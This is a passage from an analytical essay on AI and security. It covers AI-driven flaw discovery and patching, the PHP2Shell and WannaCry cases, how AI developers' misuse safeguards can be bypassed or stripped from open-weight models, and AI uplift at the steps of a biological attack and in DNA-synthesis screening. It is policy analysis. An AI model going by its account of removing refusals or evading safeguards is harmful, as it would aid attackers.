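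A hypothetical program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and its developers add 10 new ones a month. Without AI, people find 1 percent of the hidden flaws each month, or 10. All of them are worth fixing, and the team can fix 20 a month, so it keeps up until AI more than doubles the speed of discovery. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, discoveries start at 100 a month. The backlog peaks at about 580 after 22 months and takes seven and a half years to clear. If the team can fix 40 a month, the backlog peaks at about 270 and clears in less than two and a half years. Doubling the team's capacity helps so much because 10 fixes a month only offset the new flaws, so the capacity left for existing flaws triples from 10 to 30.

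The surge ends because faster discovery uses up the hidden flaws. Their number falls from 1,000 toward 100, and by then people find only about as many as developers add. In the long run, the team has to fix flaws faster than developers create them, however fast discovery is. If AI-written code raised the number of new flaws to 30 a month, a team that could fix only 20 would never catch up.

A program's backlog can grow without the program becoming less secure. In the example with 20 fixes a month, the total number of flaws, hidden and known, falls by 10 every month once AI arrives, because the team is working at full capacity. The danger is that attackers may learn about a known flaw more easily. Faghani's measure of risk counts only the flaws in the backlog, which treats undiscovered flaws as harmless. But attackers can use the same kinds of AI models to find those flaws themselves, so Faghani's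 model probably makes discovery look more dangerous than it is.

Faghani also simulated 260 connected computer systems, with AI speeding up discovery eightfold, to compare two remedies. One doubled repair capacity. The other weakened the connections by 60 percent through segmentation, which means separating parts of a network so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the next. Faghani writes in the summary that segmentation can work better than faster repair, but the detailed results suggest the opposite. The risk score was 0.66 with doubled repair capacity, 0.83 with segmentation and 0.62 with both. All the inputs were synthetic, so neither the claim nor these figures should decide how a real budget is spent.

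### When one unpatched computer endangers the others

After the maintainers release a fix, users have to install it. Someone who never updates an old game on a home computer mostly endangers that computer. On a company network, one unpatched computer can let an intruder reach the rest.

In 2017, the WannaCry program spread by itself from one unpatched computer to another. Microsoft had released a fix about two months earlier, but many organizations hadn't installed it. The program reached hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone. Its creators collected only about $250,000 in ransom.

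Faghani derives a condition for whether such an intrusion keeps spreading. The condition is simple if every computer has the same number of connections. Suppose an infected computer can reach 10 others, has a 2 percent chance of infecting each one per day, and stays infected for 10 days before someone isolates it. It then infects about 10 × 0.02 × 10 = 2 others, and the intrusion grows. If segmentation cuts the daily chance by 60 percent, the number falls to 0.8 and the intrusion dies out. Faster patching also helps, because it leaves fewer computers to infect. Defense is close to a weakest-link problem when each infected computer infects more than one other on average, because a single careless user can then endanger the whole network. When the average is well below one, most of the damage stays where it began.

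Fixes can also be delayed before they reach the user. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption program OpenSSL, had a simple fix that operators of ordinary web servers could install quickly. But many industrial controllers and network devices contained a web server that used OpenSSL. Their owners, however diligent, had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild its software with the new version, test it and send it out. Murphy and Stone report that this took weeks, or never happened if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

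### The PHP emergency

A more recent case tested nearly every stage at once. PHP is a programming language that powers most of the web, according to Kerner's *PHP2Shell explained* (2026). On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, which the press named PHP2Shell. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported that month in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

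But AI may not have been the first to find the bug. According to Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), a small team of maintainers had known about it two years earlier. If so, the best-shot stage had already succeeded in 2024 without protecting anyone, because finding a bug helps users only if someone fixes it.

The fix also came after the first attacks. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts from October 17 and mass activity shortly after the fix was released. For the first four days, even diligent website owners had no official fix to install.

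After October 21, a server could install the official fix only if it ran a recent enough version of PHP. The maintainers fixed versions 8.2 to 8.5, but versions 8.1 and older receive no official release, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. About three in four PHP services that disclose their version run 8.1 or older, according to Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*. However quickly the owners of these older services reacted, they could not install the official fix without first upgrading to a newer version.

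Outsiders can't easily measure how fast that quarter installed the fix. Censys, a company that scans the internet, tracks this by recording when a server that used to report an affected version first reports a fixed one. But sonic0002 (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell* that a fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04, a common operating system, still reports the old version number, 8.3.6. Ubuntu adds the fix to the old version instead of replacing it. Counting version numbers therefore makes patching look slower than it is.

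In another 2026 emergency, the developers of WordPress, a program for publishing websites, forced an update onto many sites to close a serious flaw. Like a good hosting provider, they could protect many sites at once. But by mid-August, about 18 percent of the affected sites in one dataset were still unpatched, according to the hosting company Falcon Internet. Some sites block automatic updates, and on others the update can fail without anyone noticing.

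Site owners often depend on someone else to update PHP, the language WordPress is written in. In Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?*, only about 30 percent of the WordPress sites studied had a current patch of PHP. The most common version was 7.4, which lost official support in November 2022. Censys found that sites tended to combine a newer WordPress with an outdated PHP. A site owner may see a reminder to update WordPress and never think about updating PHP.

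With so many servers exposed, the damage could have been enormous, but the early evidence suggests that most laggards escaped. In the second week, the security commentator Adrian Sanabria had seen attacks succeed only against honeypots and knew of no breaches. The public attack programs apparently didn't work, because the flaws were very hard to exploit. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives a similar account. Ferreira's headline in early November conflicts with these accounts, describing an exploit that "ravages servers".

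Users of cPanel, a program for managing web servers, fared worse that spring. Attackers had probably compromised more than 40,000 servers through one flaw in it, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 40,000 Servers Compromised in Ongoing cPanel Exploitation*. Those attacks also began before a fix existed, so they can't all be blamed on users who were slow to patch. The harm to an unpatched server depends on both how long it stays unpatched and how hard the flaw is to exploit.

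### The organizations that patch last

Murphy and Stone call the last organizations to adopt defenses "trailing-edge organizations". They rely on old software, have too few security staff, and are slow to install fixes. Such organizations probably make up a large part of the economy. In a UK government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor login.

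Such neglect can be a reasonable risk as long as attackers lack the capacity to use every gap, a limit Verizon also noticed. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that limit by doing more of the attackers' work, helping less skilled attackers, and making attackers harder to identify and punish.

AI also gives slow organizations less time to fix a flaw before attackers can use it. In Faghani's model, an organization is exposed for the time it takes to fix the flaw minus the time attackers take to prepare an attack, or not at all if it is faster than they are. Both times start on the day a fix comes out. An organization that takes 43 days, the median in Verizon's data, is exposed for 13 days if attackers need 30. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, it is exposed for 40. An organization that installs the fix in 5 days goes from no exposure to 2 days.

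Trailing-edge organizations get some of AI's defensive benefits without any effort. When Google or Microsoft uses AI to remove flaws from a product, customers benefit once they receive the new version. AI that watches a network for intruders or keeps a list of every server is harder to adopt, because each organization has to fit it to its own mix of systems. Such a list might have helped Equifax find the application it forgot. But Equifax had received advice to improve its inventory years before the breach and hadn't finished, so the lack of a good tool wasn't the only problem.

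Waiting for an attack before spending money on security is also riskier if many organizations do it, because they would all try to hire security staff at the same time from a pool that is already too small. The iterated weakest-link model in which waiting can be worthwhile assumes that the defender can buy a defense as soon as it needs one, which would probably not be true after a sudden wave of attacks.

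### When finding and repair deter an attacker

A defender doesn't need to remove every flaw if it can make searching for them unprofitable for attackers. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) calculate how much defense that takes. They focus on attacks on AI systems, but the same reasoning can apply to ordinary software.

The defender first commits to two rates. It finds and removes flaws at a rate m before anyone uses them, and if an attacker gets in anyway, it ends the break-in at a rate μ. The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort to put into searching. Let v be the attacker's gain per day inside the system, r the rate at which one unit of effort finds a usable flaw, and c the cost of that unit. The first bit of effort earns the attacker vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c per unit, and further effort earns less. The attacker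 therefore doesn't search at all if

mμ ≥ vr/c

Call the right-hand side T. Below this threshold, the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(mμ/T). With m and μ both equal to 1 and T equal to 4, the chance is 50 percent. Now suppose AI makes the attacker's search ten times as productive, which raises T to 40. The outcome depends on what the defender does:

| Defender's response | m | μ | Chance of a break-in |
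|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Finds and removes flaws ten times as fast | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| Also ends break-ins four times as fast | 10 | 4 | 0% |

If AI speeds up both sides equally, the odds don't change. An organization that doesn't adopt it becomes much less safe, while one that adopts it and also responds faster to break-ins can deter the attacker completely. The rate m counts only flaws that the defender has removed, so a defender who finds ten times as many flaws but puts them all in a backlog stays in the first row.

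Deterrence can also cost more than it saves. If μ is fixed, buying enough m to deter the attacker is worthwhile only if each unit costs no more than L/(2T), where L is the defender's loss per day of a break-in. With L equal to 8, the most a defender should pay per unit falls from 1 to 0.1 when T rises from 4 to 40. L includes only the defender's own loss, so a company will refuse to pay for some deterrence that would benefit society. If three-quarters of the harm falls on customers whose data leak, society would gain from deterrence at prices up to four times the most the company will pay.

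Like the argument about mass attackers, the model fits a hostile government less well than a criminal who has to make a profit. It also assumes that attackers can judge a defense in advance.

### Does AI favor defenders or expose laggards?

Anthropic expects that AI will eventually make important software much harder to hack. Murphy and Stone expect a surge of attacks on organizations that can't keep up. Both predictions may be right because they are about different defenders.

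An argument by Garfinkel and Dafoe from 2019, which Murphy and Stone summarize, explains how. A program that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can find nearly all of them. Take a program with 100 flaws, and let attackers and defenders each find the same share independently. "Up to date" in the table means that the user installs every fix as soon as defenders find the flaw:

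| Share each side finds | Flaws attackers can use against an up-to-date user | Flaws they can use against a user who never updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

As AI improves, a user who keeps their software up to date is at first less safe and then much safer, while a user who doesn't only becomes less safe. Keeping up to date makes little difference to a user's safety when attackers and defenders both find few flaws, but almost entirely determines it when both find nearly all of them.

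The table describes a program that doesn't change and whose defenders fix every flaw they find. The assumption that they fix every flaw holds best for companies like Mozilla that maintain their own code. If developers add flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, even the up-to-date user never reaches the bottom row. Defenders do better than the table shows if they get the most capable models first, because they can then fix flaws before attackers find them. Whether they keep that lead depends on how AI developers control access to the models.

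So far there is little sign that the flaws Anthropic has found are helping attackers. VulnCheck knows of only 2 out of 442 that have been used in real attacks. It takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but the number could also be low because fixes arrived in time. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers have found with their own tools.

Faster discovery can help users who share nothing with a laggard, even if the laggard never improves. The right-hand column matters more for users who are on the laggard's network or whose records it holds, because an attacker can reach them through the laggard. More discovery won't help them until someone installs the fix or cuts the connection. For an old device whose manufacturer has closed, that usually means taking it off the network or replacing it.

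## Are AI developers' misuse safeguards only as strong as the weakest developer's?

Suppose somebody who wants to break into a company's network asks an AI model for help, and the model refuses. They can try another developer's model, then a third. If any of them helps, the earlier refusals have only delayed the attacker. This suggests that developers' safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful acts, are a weakest-link defense, because an attacker can use whichever model is easiest to get help from.

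Safeguards vary enough for the question to matter. Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested leading models for the research group FAR.AI in July and found that the cost of defeating the models' safeguards differed more than a hundredfold (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

The argument needs a correction, however. A model that can't do the task is no use to the attacker, however willing it is, so the minimum runs only over models that are capable enough. Let k be a model's capability, c the cost of getting it to help, and T the capability that a task requires. The attacker's cost is then

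the lowest c among models with k ≥ T

T is much lower for writing a convincing phishing email than for breaking into a well-defended bank. One careless developer can therefore undermine every other developer's safeguards against phishing without making the break-in any easier.

### Four models and four tasks

Take four invented models:

| Model | Capability | Cost of getting help |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | $50,000 |
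| B | 8 | $20,000 |
| C | 6 | $2,000 |
| D | 4 | $100 |

The cheapest help depends on the task:

| Task | Capability needed | Models that can do it | Cheapest help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a trick email | 3 | A, B, C, D | $100 |
| Breaking into a neglected network | 5 | A, B, C | $2,000 |
| Breaking into a well-defended network | 7 | A, B | $20,000 |
| Attacking software that nobody has broken before | 9 | A | $50,000 |

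Model D has by far the weakest safeguards, and they determine what a trick email costs the attacker. They make no difference to an attack on a well-defended network, because D can't carry it out. If D's developer raised the cost of a trick email to $1,500, the other three rows would stay the same. Stronger safeguards on C would raise the cost of attacking the neglected network, but only to $20,000, because the attacker would then switch to B.

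Model A has the best safeguards, but improving them would achieve nothing for the first three tasks. Only Model A can do the hardest task, so only its developer can guard against that misuse. No rival can undermine its safeguards or make up for their absence, so the developer can't use the weakest-link argument to justify doing less. The same applies to the leading developer whenever it builds a model that can do something no other model can.

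Phishing is near the easy end of this scale. The university study of tailored phishing emails ran language models on the researchers' own hardware for under three cents per email, so better safeguards at the leading companies wouldn't have raised the cost. OpenAI's Astra is at the other end. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Safeguards on such a model are most valuable while few other models can match it.

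The argument is also weakened because capability is rarely all or nothing. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time with B's help and a tenth of the time with C's. If B's safeguards lead the attacker to use C instead, the attacker still gets help, but the chance of success falls by 80 percent.

### Why open-weight models set a lasting floor

If C is a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's website or software, the developer can later add better filters, screen requests and close accounts. None of this works for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), a downloaded copy has no such filters, its developer can't revoke access, and people can retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel,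 2025) adds that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release this way.

An open-weight release therefore gives attackers a lasting minimum level of capability. If someone released an open-weight model with a capability of 8 and a cost of $100, the first three tasks in the table would cost $100 from then on, whatever other developers did. Only the hardest task would still depend on A's safeguards.

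How soon misusers can get the abilities of the best closed models without those models' safeguards depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. The top open-weight model on that measure is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in August 2026.

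*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners in April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) sets out the results. In one test, each model tried 410 times to build a complete attack from a known flaw in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56. In a second test, on 100 tasks involving open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent, Mythos Preview on 6 percent, and GLM-5.3's predecessor on none. Because the older model couldn't do tasks this hard, its safeguards against them didn't matter. GLM-5.3 can do some of them, so its safeguards do matter, and Fasano and colleagues found them easy to bypass.

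Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about open ones. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest openly available model it had tested. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, but still trailed the leading models.

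By October 6, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made this point against calls to ban open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate wave of serious attacks, but it is weaker evidence of how people are using the model, because Z.ai can't see what they do with downloaded copies.

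A developer that releases weights can still use "unlearning" to restrict what the model knows about a dangerous subject. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes unlearning as harder to undo than many other safeguards. In the four-model example, unlearning would lower k instead of raising c. But it also makes the model less useful to people with good reasons to ask, such as scientists who need help with virology to fight a disease.

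### What developers' policies say about rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the weakest-link argument, warning that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of those recommendations were unilateral commitments in the previous version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

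Anthropic's unilateral commitments on chemical and biological weapons are still substantial. It promises to maintain at least its existing protections, which include automated filters and controls on which users are exempt from them. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, it recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger protections, so that even well-funded teams are unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

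An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors:

| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such models, or about to have them, have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
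| Strong evidence that one has a significantly better measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Free riding and weakest-link reasoning can both lead a developer to do less. But when a rival improves its safeguards, a free rider cuts back because the rival's effort now protects it, while a developer in a weakest-link problem does more because its own effort has become useful. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is therefore weakest-link reasoning, like the hospital matching the clinic's effort. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead fits the capability threshold, since the developer of the only capable model is the only defender.

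The appendix makes no commitment about what Anthropic will do if one competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards, or if Anthropic can't tell how good a competitor's safeguards are. Anthropic would still have its unilateral plans, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. But it judges the evidence about its rivals itself, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its doubts about their safeguards are honest or self-serving.

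These commitments may soon apply. The policy ties "highly capable" to a threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also tied their safeguards to what others do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI has since begun rewriting its safety rules, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face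 breach*. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommends some measures for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

OpenAI's 2025 clause follows from a pure weakest-link model. If a rival offers B's capabilities for $100, B's developer can let the cost of getting help from B fall from $20,000 to $200 without making help any cheaper for an attacker who knows about the rival. But if the rival's model is closed and its developer later raises the cost to $20,000, the cheapest help will cost $200 until B's developer restores its safeguards. In this model, any level of effort up to a limit is an equilibrium if every developer matches it, so a rule for matching others downward can leave everyone stuck at a low level. A rule for matching others upward, like Anthropic's, doesn't have this problem.

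### When the argument becomes an excuse

A rival's weak safeguards are a poor reason for a developer to do less if the harm isn't a weakest-link problem. Suppose ten developers each serve a tenth of the people who use AI for petty scams, and most of those people give up when a model refuses. Each developer can then prevent up to a tenth of the harm whatever the others do, which makes this a total-effort problem. A developer that cited its rivals' weak safeguards would be avoiding the cost of its own, which can be large. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

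Recent decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that both companies see some value in acting alone. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, yet says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

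Still, Anthropic asks more of all developers than it will do alone. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to build better ones, while its own voluntary wait is 14 days. The wait is meant to slow AI's improvement of itself, which is a separate concern from misuse. One online commenter quoted in the article suspects that both companies want protection from Google, open-source developers and China. The motive could be partly commercial even if the weakest-link argument is correct, since a shared rule would also bind competitors.

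Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that good examples will raise the minimum. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt published safety techniques and copy practices that attract talented recruits. Inventing a safeguard is close to a best-shot problem, because one developer can publish a technique that all the others can use, but adopting it is closer to a weakest-link problem. Timm and colleagues judge that developers with weak safeguards could fix the failures found in the tests by using publicly described methods that other developers already use. Those methods existed before the tests, but the hundredfold difference remained. Publishing a good technique therefore isn't enough, which is one argument for a legal minimum standard.

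### Delay, friction and adaptation

If open-weight models keep raising the level of capability available to anyone, governments could try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose such a nonproliferation policy, which would track advanced chips, secure model weights and strengthen safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues against making this the main strategy, because preventing misuse would require restricting a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly. The policy would have to cover more and more people, so it would become more intrusive and less effective.

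Bernardi and colleagues use GPT-3 to show how quickly the number of developers can grow. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. Suppose each developer has an independent 95 percent chance of keeping strong safeguards. The chance that all of them do is 86 percent with 3 developers and 23 percent with 29.

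Toner would instead treat the lag between closed and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer," a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Operators of power grids and water systems could strengthen their security, for example, and software companies could build the newest models into defensive tools. Toner still supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, because they lengthen the buffer.

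The value of a delay depends on whether defenders use it to prepare. If defenders need 12 months to prepare for a new kind of attack and the lag is 6.5 months, society is exposed for 5.5 months. Another three months of delay would cut that to 2.5 months. But if nobody starts preparing until attackers have the capability, the delay only postpones the same 12 months of exposure.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was a real-world test of this. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later, and Fasano and colleagues say the restriction gave defenders a head start. Companies such as Mozilla used that time to fix flaws in their own code, but overloaded open-source maintainers benefited much less. More funding for maintainers might have made the delay more useful.

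Safeguards also add friction, which makes some people give up. The weakest-link rule ignores this because it assumes an attacker always finds the easiest source of help. Suppose a leading model refuses 100 people who want help with an attack. If 60 give up, 30 find a service with weaker safeguards and 10 install an open-weight model, the refusals have prevented 60 attempts, even though the easiest source of help is as easy to use as before. This is a large benefit when harm grows with the number of attacks, but it is much less reassuring if one success would be catastrophic, since the 40 who persist are probably the most determined.

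A closed model's developer can also detect people who ask for dangerous help. If four developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of spotting an attacker who approaches them, an attacker who tries all four has a 59 percent chance of being spotted at least once. Closing that person's account at one company won't achieve much unless the company warns the others or the police. An attacker can avoid detection by going straight to an open-weight model, so detection helps most with tasks that only closed models can do.

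Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive at once. Six or seven months is enough time to repair a web browser but not to replace the outdated computers in a country's hospitals. Work on defenses that take years has to begin before any model has the dangerous capability, so Toner also wants better forecasts of what the next models will be able to do.

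## Which parts of defense against AI-assisted biological attack depend on the weakest link?

Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to plan it, obtain materials, do skilled laboratory work and release the result. Failure at any step ends the attempt, so the overall chance of success can't be higher than the chance at the hardest step. One strong barrier can therefore protect everyone, even if the others are weak.

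### Five steps, one of them hard

Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker's chances at them are 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. Each figure is the chance of success once the earlier steps have worked, so we can multiply them:

| Change | Overall chance | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 1 |
| AI raises one easy step from 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.1% | 1.8 times |
| AI raises the hardest step from 0.1 to 0.5 | 3.1% | 5 times |
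| AI raises all four easy steps to 0.9 | 6.6% | 10.5 times |
| Defenders cut one easy step from 0.5 to 0.05 | 0.06% | one tenth |

Help with a single easy step can't do much harm, because a 0.5 chance of success can at most double, whereas a 0.1 chance can rise tenfold. A test that finds an AI model useful for biology therefore means little until we know which step the model helps with. Easy steps still matter in combination, since a model that makes all of them nearly certain adds more risk than one that removes the main obstacle.

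Defenders can work on whichever step is easiest to block, because halving an attacker's chance of completing any step halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds, however hard that step already was.

The table covers an attacker who gets one try at each step. With three independent tries, the chance of success is 0.875 at an easy step and 0.271 at the hard one, and the chance of completing every step rises to 16 percent, about 25 times the original figure. A barrier that also exposes the attacker can prevent these retries, so it is much more useful than one that only makes an attempt fail.

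### What the trials measured

Many people expected a lack of hands-on skill to stop an amateur at the laboratory steps. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI changes this in a randomized trial for the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. From June 26 to August 22, 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus. They could try each task as often as they liked.

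Half of the trial's participants could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. For most of the trial, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

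| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core completion the researchers had assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core completion that experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |

AI made no measurable difference to the main result, but with only nine successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times the internet group's rate. Even if AI had tripled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 73 percent chance of detecting the effect.

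Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI raised success at a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. If three tasks were independent and AI improved each one 1.4-fold, the chance of completing all three would rise about 2.7-fold, but the researchers' estimate for the three core tasks is only 1.3-fold. One likely reason is that the same able people tend to succeed at several tasks, so gains on separate tasks don't multiply in full.

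The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, which more than half of the internet group managed without that help. This resembles the second row of the five-step table, where AI improves a step that was already fairly easy. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the nine participants who finished did not show they could carry out the whole process.

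Results on computer-based tasks are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four sets of questions for which the study had expert scores. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using the models as effectively as they could have.

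*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that AI can supply knowledge but not practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND, reviewed the Active Site participants' notebooks and AI conversations. Part of the DNA task was a puzzle that could be solved entirely on a computer, and the models often gave wrong answers to it. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, but only 29 used a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

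If all 60 had started with the right combination and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who solved the puzzle may also have been better in the laboratory. It still suggests that bad advice accounted for a good part of what looked like a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect new trials could show more uplift.

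The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence about current models, but practical skill still seems to matter, even for professionals. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

Even a large gain in laboratory skill doesn't necessarily raise the overall risk by as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgment, not a measurement, but it is what we should expect if other steps limit the attacker and some people capable of an attack don't need AI's help.

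### One lax supplier among twenty

Many biologists order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier can compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and can check who the customer is. This makes obtaining DNA a promising step to block. But a buyer needs only one supplier to fill the order, so blocking this step is itself a weakest-link problem.

Suppose 19 of 20 suppliers catch 95 percent of dangerous orders, and the twentieth doesn't screen at all. The chance that a supplier stops a dangerous order depends on what the buyer knows:

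| Suppliers' screening | Buyer who picks at random | Buyer who knows the laxest supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 19 catch 95%, one catches none | 90% | 0% |
| 19 catch 99%, one catches none | 94% | 0% |
| 19 catch 95%, one catches 50% | 93% | 50% |
| All 20 catch 95% | 95% | 95% |

If 19 of 20 suppliers screen orders carefully, a buyer who knows which one doesn't can order from it. Modest screening at that supplier would stop the buyer half the time, while better screening at the other 19 would make no difference.

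Keeping buyers from learning which suppliers have weak screening is therefore also a defense. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out four goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. The first two are that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent of providers recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The other two are that DNA stays cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, and that there is enough secrecy that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

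Those targets would leave a substantial gap. If 80 percent of suppliers screened orders and 90 percent of those recognized a dangerous one, 72 percent of all suppliers would stop it. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would get the order filled 28 percent of the time, and the remaining protection would depend on buyers not knowing which suppliers would fill it.

Secrecy also works only if a refusal has consequences. In the first row of the table, a buyer who can keep trying suppliers will eventually reach the one that doesn't screen. If the first refusal leads to a report and the police stop the buyer, the buyer's chance of success stays at about 10 percent. Reporting determines whether the average supplier or the worst one matters more. Monrad and colleagues call passing signs of misuse to law enforcement an increasingly crucial complement to refusals.

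The police can't investigate every flagged order, however. If one order in 100,000 is dangerous and the screening software wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless orders, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every dangerous order. Suppliers have to resolve most of these themselves by checking who the customer is and why they want the DNA. A supplier that checks sequences but not customers will either send the police more reports than they can handle or ignore its own warnings.

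### When AI redesigns the sequence

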